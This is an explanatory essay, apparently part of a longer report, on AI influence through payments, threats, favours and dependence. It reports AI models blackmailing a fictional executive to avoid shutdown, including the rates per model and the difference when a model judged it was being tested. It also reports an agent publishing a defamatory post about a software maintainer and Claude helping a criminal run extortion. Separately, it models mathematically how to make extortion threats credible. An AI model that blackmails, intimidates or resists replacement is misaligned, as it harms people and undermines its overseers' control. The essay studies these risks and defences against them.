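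People may also bargain harder with an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which groups of three divided 12 points. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first proposed giving the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. If this carries over to other deals, an AI would have to pay somewhat more than a person for the same thing.

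None of these experiments combined an offer of money with an AI's argument for a claim. To test the combination, researchers would need four groups: one that hears the argument, one that is offered money, one that gets both and one that gets neither. The argument and the offer might reinforce each other, or the offer might make people suspicious of the argument.

### What limits bribery?

Offering money can backfire. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, had either a man or a small robot controlled by a nearby experimenter offer free cookies to people passing through a university in New Zealand. Some passers-by were also offered $2 to eat the cookie. The $2 cut the share who accepted from about 65% to 24% when the man made the offer, and from about 61% to 30% when the robot did.

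Lebrun and colleagues think that people who get an unusually generous offer without a good explanation imagine hidden drawbacks, such as that a free cookie is poisoned. The Swedish vaccination payment didn't put people off, perhaps because they could see why someone would pay them to get vaccinated. An AI could reduce suspicion by giving a believable reason for its generosity, but then it would be relying on words again.

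The recipient also has to expect to be paid. Campos-Mercade and colleagues warn that their result may depend on people trusting the researchers to pay, and that offers from a company or government might work less well. Paying in advance removes this doubt, but the recipient can then keep the money and do nothing.

Rivals can bid too, as they could on Manifold. If the wholesaler's sales agent pays the shopkeeper £60 to put its product on her last free shelf, a competitor can offer £80. Bidding favours whoever has the most to gain, who may not be the seller with the better product.

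Cost matters most when an AI wants to influence many people, because payments, unlike words, don't get cheaper per person as the audience grows. Offering the Swedish payment to a million similar people would cost about $18 million and produce about 42,000 extra vaccinations. Keeping a million Fox viewers on CNN would cost about $375 million a month, and they would probably switch back when the payments stopped.

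Payments make more sense when one person's decision is worth a lot, as when an official awards contracts or an engineer can unlock a server. Bribery laws cover such people. In Britain, for example, offering someone money to do their job improperly is a crime even if they refuse. If an AI makes the offer, a court can still punish the official who takes the money and any human who told the AI to offer it.

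Bribes also leave evidence. A bank keeps records of its transfers, and most cryptocurrency payments stay on a public ledger, where investigators can sometimes connect them to a name. An official who fears being traced may refuse the bribe, or may take the money and award the contract to someone else, knowing the briber can hardly sue to get it back.

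## When would people believe an AI's threat?

An AI that can't afford to bribe an official could threaten her instead. Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a promise costs the sender something when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent approaches 100 shopkeepers and 80 of them do what it asks. If it promised each of them £60 for agreeing, the wholesaler owes £4,800. If it threatened them with a penalty that costs the wholesaler £60 to impose, punishing the 20 who refused costs £1,200. But once a shopkeeper has refused, punishing her costs the wholesaler money and can't change her decision, so she may doubt that it would carry out the threat.

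### What the target has to believe

A threat works only if its target believes that the sender can do the harm, would do it if she refused, and wouldn't do it if she complied.

For a threat to be believed, people must think that whoever makes it would carry it out, not only that they could. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling retells a scene from a Joseph Conrad novel in which the London police leave an anarchist alone because he carries explosives he can set off with one hand, and they believe he would blow himself up. The anarchist's young companion wonders why they would believe anything so absurd.

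The target also needs some assurance that complying will spare her, though Schelling notes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the sender may leave this assurance unspoken.

Suppose an AI agent has copied a shopkeeper's private messages and demands money for not publishing them. Publication would do her £1,000 worth of harm. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent will publish them if she refuses and a 30% chance that it will do so even if she pays. Her expected loss from publication is £500 if she refuses and £300 if she pays, so paying is worth at most £200 to her. Other beliefs would give other limits:

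| Chance of harm if she refuses | Chance of harm if she pays | Most that paying is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | £200 |
| 70% | 30% | £400 |
| 50% | 10% | £400 |
| 50% | 50% | £0 |
| 100% | 0% | £1,000 |

The agent gains as much by making its promise of silence 20 points more believable as by making its threat 20 points more believable. Threatening something worse may not help. If the harm were £3,000 but sounded so far-fetched that she put the chance of it at 25% if she refused and 20% if she paid, paying would be worth only £150.

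### Why a promise of silence is hard to believe

An agent that returns a stolen file can keep a copy, unlike a thief who returns a painting. The agent can prove that it has the shopkeeper's messages by quoting one, but it can't prove that it hasn't kept another copy. Even if it meant to keep its word, it couldn't guarantee what its operator, the company that stores its logs, or a thief who breaks in later would do with the messages. It could also come back next month with the same demand.

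Schelling describes a kidnapper with a similar problem. He would like to release his prisoner, who would gladly promise not to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. In desperation, the prisoner could confess to something the kidnapper could use as blackmail. An AI can offer little leverage of this kind because it owns nothing and can't go to prison. Its operator could give the shopkeeper a signed confession of extortion, but is unlikely to. A bond wouldn't help much either, since a judge could rarely tell who had leaked the messages.

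### What software could threaten

Threats differ in what the sender has to control and in how easily the target can check it.

| Threat | What the sender must control | What the target can check | Does compliance end the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a secret | A copy of it and a way to publish | Whether the sender can quote it | She can't tell, because copies may remain |
| Damaging a reputation | Accounts or websites that people read | Whether they exist and have an audience | Only until the next post |
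| Destroying data | The data and every backup | Whether a backup works and who can alter it | Yes, if she recovers the data and shuts the sender out |
| Withdrawing access | An account or service she uses | Who has the power to close it | She can see that it still works, but the sender may threaten again |

An attack on someone's reputation doesn't require a real secret, because the sender can make up a false one. Threats to withdraw access are easier to believe if the sender can withdraw it in small steps. In Schelling's example, a country that receives foreign aid may not believe a threat to end all of it, because that would be so painful for both sides, but the donor can credibly threaten to cut a little for each misuse of funds.

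### Would automation make a threat more believable?

Carrying out a threat usually gains the sender nothing, so the sender has to convince the target that it would do so anyway. It can stake its reputation on following through, or give up the power to change its mind. Schelling also suggests handing the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and doesn't suffer the consequences. An AI could fill that role because software would still follow its instructions after a refusal, when its operator might back down.

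But the target has to know about the arrangement, and from outside, a system that will automatically publish her messages looks the same as an email claiming that one exists. If the operator can still switch the system off, as with most delegated control, they can still change their mind. Automation can also weaken the assurance that complying will prevent the harm. Schelling mentions watchdogs that bite people who haven't trespassed, and software that might publish the messages by mistake would likewise give the target less reason to comply.

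A sender can also threaten a chance of harm rather than a certainty. Suppose the penalty is again £1,000, the demand is £100, and the target trusts the sender to spare her if she pays. Any chance of punishment above 10% is enough to make paying worthwhile. Now suppose that punishing someone costs the sender £900, and that one target in five won't pay whatever the threat, perhaps because they never read the message. If the sender always punishes refusal, it loses £100 per target on average:

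0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £900 = −£100.

If it punishes refusal only just over 10% of the time, it gains about £62.

Schelling used this idea to explain why a small war could deter a superpower. Neither side could be sure of keeping it small, so the danger didn't depend on anyone's willingness to start a nuclear war. An operator could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody can be sure what its AI agent will do. That makes harm more believable if the target refuses, but also if the target complies. If the shopkeeper's chances of harm both rose by ten points, to 60% after refusing and 40% after paying, paying would still be worth only £200.

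Disposable identities mostly make an AI's threats less credible. A gang that extorts many victims under one name has some reason to keep its word, because future victims may hear if it doesn't. An AI agent that can open a new account tomorrow loses little by bluffing or breaking a promise. It also has less to fear from retaliation, so it is freer to carry out a threat, but its target has no past record to help her judge whether it would.

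### Blackmail in simulations

Researchers can learn how often an AI model would make a threat by running it through the same situation hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports such tests, run in 2025 on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that managed email at a fictional company and could send emails without approval. The emails it read showed that an executive called Kyle was going to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

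In one version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement system had other aims. In another, Alex had no such goal, and the replacement would have the same priorities. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle. The table shows how often some of them did so in 100 attempts each.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
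| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when Alex faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

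These rates measure how often models made threats, not whether anyone would have believed them. In one message, Claude promised Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." A real Kyle would have known that Claude could read his email. But he might have doubted that Claude would carry out the threat, since exposing him once the shutdown was certain would not have saved it. He might also have doubted the promise of confidentiality, since giving in would mean continuing to work with a system that still had the emails and had already blackmailed him.

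Anthropic wrote the scenario to leave the model few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They acknowledge that putting the affair right next to the shutdown may have made it a Chekhov's gun, a detail introduced early in a story so that it can be used later. A model might have used the affair because doing so seemed to be part of the plot.

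The contrived scenario can't fully explain the threats. An outside researcher gradually removed the less realistic details but never found a version in which Claude Opus 4 behaved consistently well. Anthropic had Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test before it acted. The model made the threat in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this comparison is only suggestive.

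An operator's instructions can greatly affect how often a model resorts to blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier*, which reports a 2026 rerun of the test with 22 models and about 7,000 responses, cites an earlier result in which more permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations cut its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning behind each choice cut it to 3%. Training on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data, even though those examples were much less like the test.

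Later results are less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning signs about the model's aims. But *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports that the company has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". In follow-up work on realistic tests, Anthropic still found signs in some runs that a model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. None involved blackmail, but the company's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour that serious. A perfect score on one well-known blackmail scenario is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

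### An agent's attack on a real person

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires that a human understand any new code. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had picked a task labelled as suitable for newcomers.

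The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. He describes it as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. The attempt failed, and the agent later apologised, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

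This was an attack rather than a threat, because the agent published the post without first telling Shambaugh how he could prevent it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) makes the same distinction in its version of the blackmail test, where passing on someone's secret counts as blackmail only if the sender makes its release conditional. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wasn't blackmailing Kyle in the run where it just told his wife about the affair. But an attack can make later threats more believable, because a maintainer who has read about Shambaugh knows that at least one agent has published such a post.

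Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to write the post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Willison also judged the agent fairly autonomous. 404 Media was more cautious. Its article *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had passed off their own activity as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

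The agent had a human operator who could have stopped it and who later came forward. But when the post appeared, Shambaugh couldn't tell who the operator was, and no company had the power to shut the agent down. A person under attack can't easily distinguish an agent with an anonymous owner from one that nobody controls.

### Extortion by a human with an AI's help

The best-documented real threats come from people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins, analysed the stolen files, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The demands typically ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. A human chose to commit the crime and would receive any ransom, though Claude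 made some of the decisions.

Anthropic's reconstruction of one note shows how the criminal tried to establish each belief a threat requires. The note listed the stolen files and offered a sample, which a victim could check. It set a deadline and described what would happen afterwards. The criminal also promised to destroy the data after payment and to verify the deletion, but nobody can verify that no copies remain.

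The criminal's plans give a further reason to doubt that promise, because they included selling an organisation's data to other criminals and extorting the individuals named in it, as well as extorting the organisation itself. A victim who knew this would see a real chance of harm even after paying. The case shows that AI can help one person make many detailed threats. It doesn't show how many people believed them, because Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

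### How could a target respond?

If the agent demands £150 from the shopkeeper, paying is slightly better for her than refusing, because her expected loss is £450 rather than £500. She may still do better with a policy of never paying, if it stops people from threatening her. Schelling points out that she has to make her stubbornness known before the sender commits itself, since afterwards both of them may suffer. The policy works less well against an AI that can send 10,000 threats for almost nothing and doesn't care who refuses. Even if only ten people paid, it would collect £1,500, so deterring it would require nearly everyone to refuse.

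An organisation can go further and take away its employees' power to comply with threats. Banks put time locks on their vaults, and some universities don't let instructors change a grade once they have recorded it. If cancelling the AI's replacement had required two executives' approval, blackmailing Kyle alone wouldn't have been enough.

Reporting a threat can bring in people with more power to stop it. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 extortion and shared technical details with other organisations. A provider can't ban the account when the agent uses a downloaded model on an unknown person's computer, although the police may still find that person. The shopkeeper can also tell the people she most wants to hide the messages from about them herself. If this reduces the harm of publication from £1,000 to £300, and the chances of publication with and without payment stay the same,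 paying is worth only £60.

Backups protect against the destruction of data if the sender can't reach them too, but they don't prevent disclosure. The criminal in the 2025 case threatened to publish files rather than lock them, so the victims' backups were no defence.

Removing an AI's access works best before it has anything to threaten with. Schelling advises anyone who expects a threat to act before the sender can make it. Kyle's company could have cut off Alex's access to email before using email to discuss replacing it. Anthropic recommends giving agents only the information they need and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. If an agent has already copied the shopkeeper's messages elsewhere, cutting off its access to her account only stops it from collecting more.

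## Do useful services make people more willing to agree?

Most AI systems don't pay or threaten people, but they do offer help, which may make people more willing to agree with them later. Suppose a bank's AI adviser notices that a customer is still paying for an insurance policy she no longer needs, and cancelling it saves her £200 a year. A week later, the adviser suggests that she move her savings into the bank's fund. The earlier help might affect her answer by showing that the adviser is competent, suggesting that it is on her side, or making her feel that she owes it something.

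| What the help does | Effect on what she believes | Effect on what she agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| Shows competence | She trusts its other claims about money more | She follows advice that she now thinks is right |
| Suggests goodwill | She trusts it more where the bank's interests differ from hers | She follows advice with less checking |
| Creates a felt duty to repay | None | She does it a favour, even at some cost to herself |

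If the adviser had saved her neighbour £200 instead, she would have learned just as much about its skill but would owe it nothing. A sense of debt could also lead her to do things unrelated to money, such as filling in a survey for the bank, and should fade once she has repaid the favour.

### Favours between people

The sociologist Gouldner (1960) proposed in *The Norm of Reciprocity* that people everywhere follow a rule that they should help, and not injure, those who have helped them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*, he thought almost every society had some version of the rule, with exemptions for the very young, the sick and the old.

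The best-known test is Dennis Regan's 1971 experiment, described in The Copywriter Club's *P2 2-3 Reciprocity*. A researcher posing as a fellow participant gave some students a Coke, then asked all the students to buy raffle tickets at 25 cents each. Those who got a Coke bought twice as many tickets as those who didn't, and they nearly always spent more than the Coke was worth. The Coke gave them no information about their chances in the raffle, so it seems to have led them to buy more tickets without changing their beliefs about the tickets.

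A favour can also make people like whoever did it, and they may comply for that reason. Regan thought obligation mattered more, while a 2003 study by Goei and colleagues favoured liking. Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, tried to separate the two. A helper showed students the way to a room and asked them to come back later to shelve some books. On the way, the helper bumped into a passer-by and apologised, swore at them or said nothing. Shaw concluded from three such experiments that no amount of obligation makes people comply with a helper they dislike. The first experiment, with 60 students, fits this poorly, because students helped the rude person about as often as the silent one. (Shaw suspected that some of them found the insult funny.)

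*The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999) found that a small favour made 166 students more likely to comply with a request, even when they thought the person who did the favour wouldn't find out. So people don't return favours only to look good.

### Postcards from Dhaka

Falk (2004), in *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange*, tested gifts on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. In December 2001, a charity sent 9,846 letters, mostly to households in and around Zurich, asking for money for schools for street children in Dhaka. A random third of the letters contained one postcard with a child's painting, and another third contained four. The charity described the cards as a gift from the children, which recipients could keep or give away.

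| Gift | Letters | Share who donated | Average donation per letter | Share who donated to the next appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,262 | 12.2% | 7.56 francs | 9.6% |
| One postcard | 3,237 | 14.4% | 8.37 francs | 8.9% |
| Four postcards | 3,347 | 20.6% | 12.21 francs | 8.6% |

One card raised the share of donors by 18% and four cards raised it by 70%. (Falk gives 17% and 75%, apparently from rounded shares.) Four cards cost about half a franc, which the University of Zurich paid, and raised the average donation per letter by 4.65 francs. The averages leave out donations above 500 francs because a single gift of 20,000 francs would have dominated them. In the next appeal, about twelve weeks later, the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, so the cards don't seem to have just made people give earlier.

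The cards gave little information about how well the charity runs schools, so competence is an unlikely explanation. Falk doubts that four cards would draw much more attention to the letter than one, though one might have drawn some. A feeling of obligation fits the results better. Falk warns that the gifts may have worked because they were a surprise, and that people who get used to them may stop feeling obliged. People who use an AI system every day have come to expect its help, so they may not feel obliged by it either.

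### Do people return favours to machines?

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. It gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. In the second, a computer asked them to compare colours on its screen to help it build a palette that matched human perception. They could stop whenever they liked. Half did both tasks on the same computer, and the others moved to an identical one for the second.

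Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds versus 60) and made fewer mistakes. Since both groups had received equally good help, neither a better mood nor a higher opinion of computers can explain the difference. People who had received poor results made more mistakes if they stayed at the same computer, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation.

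However, the published statistics may contain a misprint. They imply that the number of comparisons typically varied by only about one from person to person within a group, which is very little for a task that people could stop at any time.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues did not find the effect in a similar experiment, reported in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (2012). Their computer advised students on which items to keep after a plane crash in the desert, then asked them to rank colours by brightness. A helpful version gave relevant facts and led to a score of 47 out of 50, while an unhelpful one gave useless facts and led to a score of 13. Students did no more rankings for the helpful computer than for the unhelpful one.

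Nobody in this version moved to a different computer, so it isn't an exact repeat. But if people both reward helpful computers and punish unhelpful ones, comparing the two kinds should make the effect easier to see. The sample was small, and the number of rankings varied a lot between students. Gerritsen and colleagues dropped seven of their 61 participants for doing far more rankings than the others, which could have hidden an effect if most of the seven had used the helpful computer.

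They suggest that people may have changed, since the students of 2012 had grown up with computers. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* supports this, reporting that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers as if they were people, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that came out of the 1990s experiments.) Heyselaar (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Leichtmann and Nitsch could not reproduce a related finding, from *Are People Polite to Computers* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), with robots in 2020.

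Experiments on returning favours to robots have produced conflicting results. In *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, Moberg, Downs and colleagues (2024) adapted Regan's test to a humanoid robot called Pepper, with 72 participants. People were more likely to buy raffle tickets at Pepper's request if it had first done them a favour.

Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016), in *Can a Robot Bribe a Human*, found the reverse, with people giving significantly less help to a robot that had deliberately lost to them. Sixty people played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a small robot, earning 50 cents per win. For some of them, the robot sometimes changed its move to lose, which earned them 20–25% more money. The robot then asked all the players to describe a stack of icons to it, a task the researchers had deliberately made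 tedious.

The two favours were very different. Only 10% of Sandoval's participants reported the cheating in a questionnaire, and people who don't notice a favour can't feel indebted for it. That would explain why the extra money didn't get the robot more help, but not why it got less help than a robot that played fairly. Perhaps its behaviour made it seem faulty, as three participants said in interviews. An AI that improves someone's spam filter without their noticing may also get no credit for it.

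### What has been shown for language models?

Nobody seems to have repeated Fogg and Nass's experiment with a language model. The closest recent study is *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), in which an AI agent called Chati told people it was developing a messaging app and asked for their help. The study measured how helping Chati affected people's well-being, but it didn't vary whether Chati had helped them first, so it can't show whether being helped made people more willing to help.

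Slight evidence suggests that people feel less obliged by generosity from an AI than by generosity from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou asked people how acceptable it was to refuse various offers in the ultimatum game, where refusing leaves both sides with nothing. People found it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer made by a language model on someone's behalf than one made by a human. But these are opinions about what is acceptable, and an earlier experiment they cite found that people were less likely to refuse generous offers from an AI.

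Competence is the only one of the three effects with direct support for current chatbots. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were much more likely to believe a model that had been right before than one that had been wrong. In the week-long chats studied by Gressel and colleagues, people installed an app at the AI's request. This suggests that an AI can also build up something like goodwill, but the researchers didn't compare helpful partners with unhelpful ones. The idea that users will feel indebted to a chatbot comes from experiments on people, older computers and robots.

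It is also unclear whom a grateful user would feel indebted to. *Computers are social actors*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes a 2011 study by Hong and Sundar in which people using cloud services judged the company behind the service rather than the machine in front of them. If that holds for chatbots, the bank's customer may feel grateful to the bank. That would suit the bank, which wants her savings, but an AI with an aim of its own might gain less.

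### Is free help a costly signal?

Help is good evidence of goodwill if someone who wished the receiver harm would not have bothered to give it. That depends on how much effort the help took, not on how much it benefited the receiver. When a human helps, effort and benefit are often similar, since saving someone several hours of paperwork usually takes hours. An AI can provide a large benefit with very little effort.

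Suppose a human adviser spends a day, worth £300, sorting out a customer's finances for free, while an AI does the same work for a penny's worth of computing. Suppose also that a dishonest helper could take £10,000 from each customer it won over. Free help that cost £300 would pay for itself only if it won over more than 3% of customers, but at a penny it would need to win over just more than one in a million. A dishonest helper who expected to win over one customer in 100 would therefore help everyone if the help cost a penny, and no one if it cost £300.

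A customer learns something about the helper's motives from the £300 favour but almost nothing from the penny one. A million penny favours cost £10,000 in total, which a swindler could recover from a single victim. Even the £300 favour doesn't guarantee good motives, because a swindler who picks targets carefully might still profit by succeeding with one in ten. Romance scammers spend weeks on a single victim for this reason.

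Some free services do cost their provider real money. If the bank spends £5 a month on each customer's use of the adviser and charges nothing, it presumably expects to earn the money back. The subsidy suggests that the bank thinks people will like the service enough to stay, much as an honest seller can afford to advertise because customers return. But the bank would pay the same subsidy if it expected to earn the money back from fund fees, so the subsidy isn't evidence that the advice about the fund is impartial.

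A provider may profit from giving help that collects data. If a conversation costs a bank 1p to run and gives it information worth 5p, the bank has gained 4p by the time the conversation ends. The customer has given her data in exchange for the help, whether or not she realises it, so she owes the bank nothing more.

Shaw points out that a favour someone would have done for anybody may create no feeling of debt, and most of a chatbot's help is of this kind. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) reports that people also feel less obliged to return favours at work than personal ones, partly because they doubt the giver's motive. But the psychologist Robert Cialdini writes in Scientific American that free samples leave shoppers feeling indebted, even though shops give them to everyone. Falk's postcards were mass-produced too, and they still worked. Recipients may not have thought about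 how many others got them. A chatbot that calls its user by name and remembers her problems could make mass-produced help feel even more personal.

### Does good help in one field justify trust in another?

The bank's customer knows that the adviser is good at finding wasted insurance payments. How much this should raise her opinion of its investment advice depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated. Suppose half of all AI advisers choose investments well, but 60% of those that are good with household bills do. Her estimate of the chance that this adviser chooses investments well should then rise from 50% to 60%. Finding a badly chosen investment would have been much better evidence, because that task is closer to choosing investments.

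A useful service may be even weaker evidence of an adviser's motives in other matters than of its skill in them. The bank loses little when she cancels an insurance policy that another company sold her, so its adviser has no reason to hide the saving, but it does have a reason to exaggerate the fund's merits. A hostile adviser would also have told her about the insurance, just as it would make accurate predictions while the stakes were low.

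Research on AI advice has shown more about how people judge a single answer than about whether their trust spreads to other subjects. Jones and colleagues used only reasoning questions, so their students had good reason to rely on an adviser that had just answered four of them correctly. An experiment to test whether trust spreads would have the AI do well at one task, such as travel planning, and then give poor advice on another, such as tax.

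An AI could limit the problem by telling people when a question is outside its area of skill. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) gave people an AI helper that stated its confidence in each recommendation. They followed its wrong advice more often when its stated confidence was too high than when it was accurate. So people pay attention to such warnings but depend on the AI to give them honestly, and a bank that wants to sell its fund has little reason to let its adviser sound unsure.

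To tell a justified inference from misplaced gratitude, the customer can imagine that the adviser had saved someone else the £200 before recommending the fund to her. That would be equally good evidence of its skill. If she would turn down the fund in that case but feels she should accept it now, she is probably repaying a favour. If the fund charges 0.4% a year, holding £50,000 in it costs her £200 a year, as much as the adviser saved her. She could return the favour by writing a good review instead, which would take five minutes.

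## What influence does dependence on an AI service give?

Someone who feels no gratitude towards an AI service may still do what its provider wants, because leaving would cost her something. Her dependence on the service is the size of that loss. She might lose:

- saved work, such as years of budgets in a format no other program reads
- skills that she has let slip, or that are only useful with this product
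- income, if she can't meet her clients' deadlines without it
- companionship
- access to other things she reaches through it, such as accounts she signs in to with it

Heavy use alone isn't dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening could buy a cookbook tomorrow and lose very little.

### Switching costs and the hold-up problem

Suppose the bank's AI adviser is worth £50 a month to a customer, and the best alternative is worth £20. Moving would also cost her £120 once, mostly in time spent copying records and explaining her finances again. Economists call this a switching cost. If she expects to need an adviser for another year, staying is worth

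12 × £50 = £600,

and leaving is worth

12 × £20 − £120 = £120.

The bank can therefore impose a burden worth up to £480 over the year, or £40 a month, without making it worthwhile for her to leave. It could charge her more, show her more advertising or demand more of her data. It could also insist that she keep her savings in its fund and pay the fees.

She would put up with £30 of the £40 even if moving were free, because the adviser is that much better than its rival. The other £10 is the switching cost spread over 12 months. If she expected to stay two years, that £10 would fall to £5. If she expected to stay six months or less, moving would never be worthwhile, and the bank could take almost the full £50 before she gave up on AI advisers altogether.

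The bank had to compete for the customer before she signed up. Once she has put in work that is worth less anywhere else, the bank can change the terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can hurt the bank too, because a customer who expects it may never upload her records. A contract that fixes the price would help them both, but one that fixes the quality of the advice is much harder to write.

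In practice, a company seldom knows exactly how much each customer would tolerate, and it loses some customers if it guesses too high. An adviser that has read all of a customer's financial records could guess better than most.

### How dependence turns into influence

The bank could threaten to close the customer's account unless she moves her savings. As with other threats, she may doubt that the bank would follow through, since it would lose a customer. She can also see the demand and report it to a regulator.

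Fear of losing an AI service can influence people who depend on it, even if no one demands anything of them. A translator who earns her living with one AI service might keep quiet about its faults for fear that the company will close her account, even if nobody there has ever thought of doing so.

An assistant that sorts a user's email and summarises their news can influence them by leaving things out. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the era of the early language model GPT-3, describes a hypothetical assistant that is reliable on everyday matters its user can check. The user then trusts it on matters they can't check, lets it filter what they read, and finds it hard to switch products. The essay gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be feasible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, though it called its numbers "very made-up".

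Finally, a user who has followed 200 suggestions may follow the next one out of habit. If a free and identical replacement for the service appeared, threats and fear would no longer influence her, but she might defer to the replacement just as readily.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought it back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026).

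In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One person used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

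Few of the posts mentioned moving to another company's AI. Lai suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model couldn't take it elsewhere, so they protested instead. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to demand rights or a choice (52%, compared with 15% of posts that hardly mentioned losing a choice), but only 31 posts described it that way. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so they show what some users felt but can't establish how common those feelings were.

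OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models sounded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand if it counts users without a subscription, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. People protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

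OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to software developers. But Wu notes that four days later the company withdrew the developer version that was updated to match ChatGPT's, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the newest available. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, so anyone who had settled for it had to switch again within weeks.

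These events are evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o, not that GPT-4o wanted to keep running. Users organised the campaign, and OpenAI made each decision. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Training that rewarded replies people liked could have this effect without the model aiming for it. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Still, attached users would help a future model that did want to keep running. GPT-4o's users got it another six months.

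Users have also lost AI companions from smaller companies. Lai describes earlier research on users of an app called Soulmate. When it closed, some tried to recreate their companion on another service, and others mourned it as dead. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt that their companion had died.

### Does using a chatbot make people dependent?

The best causal evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

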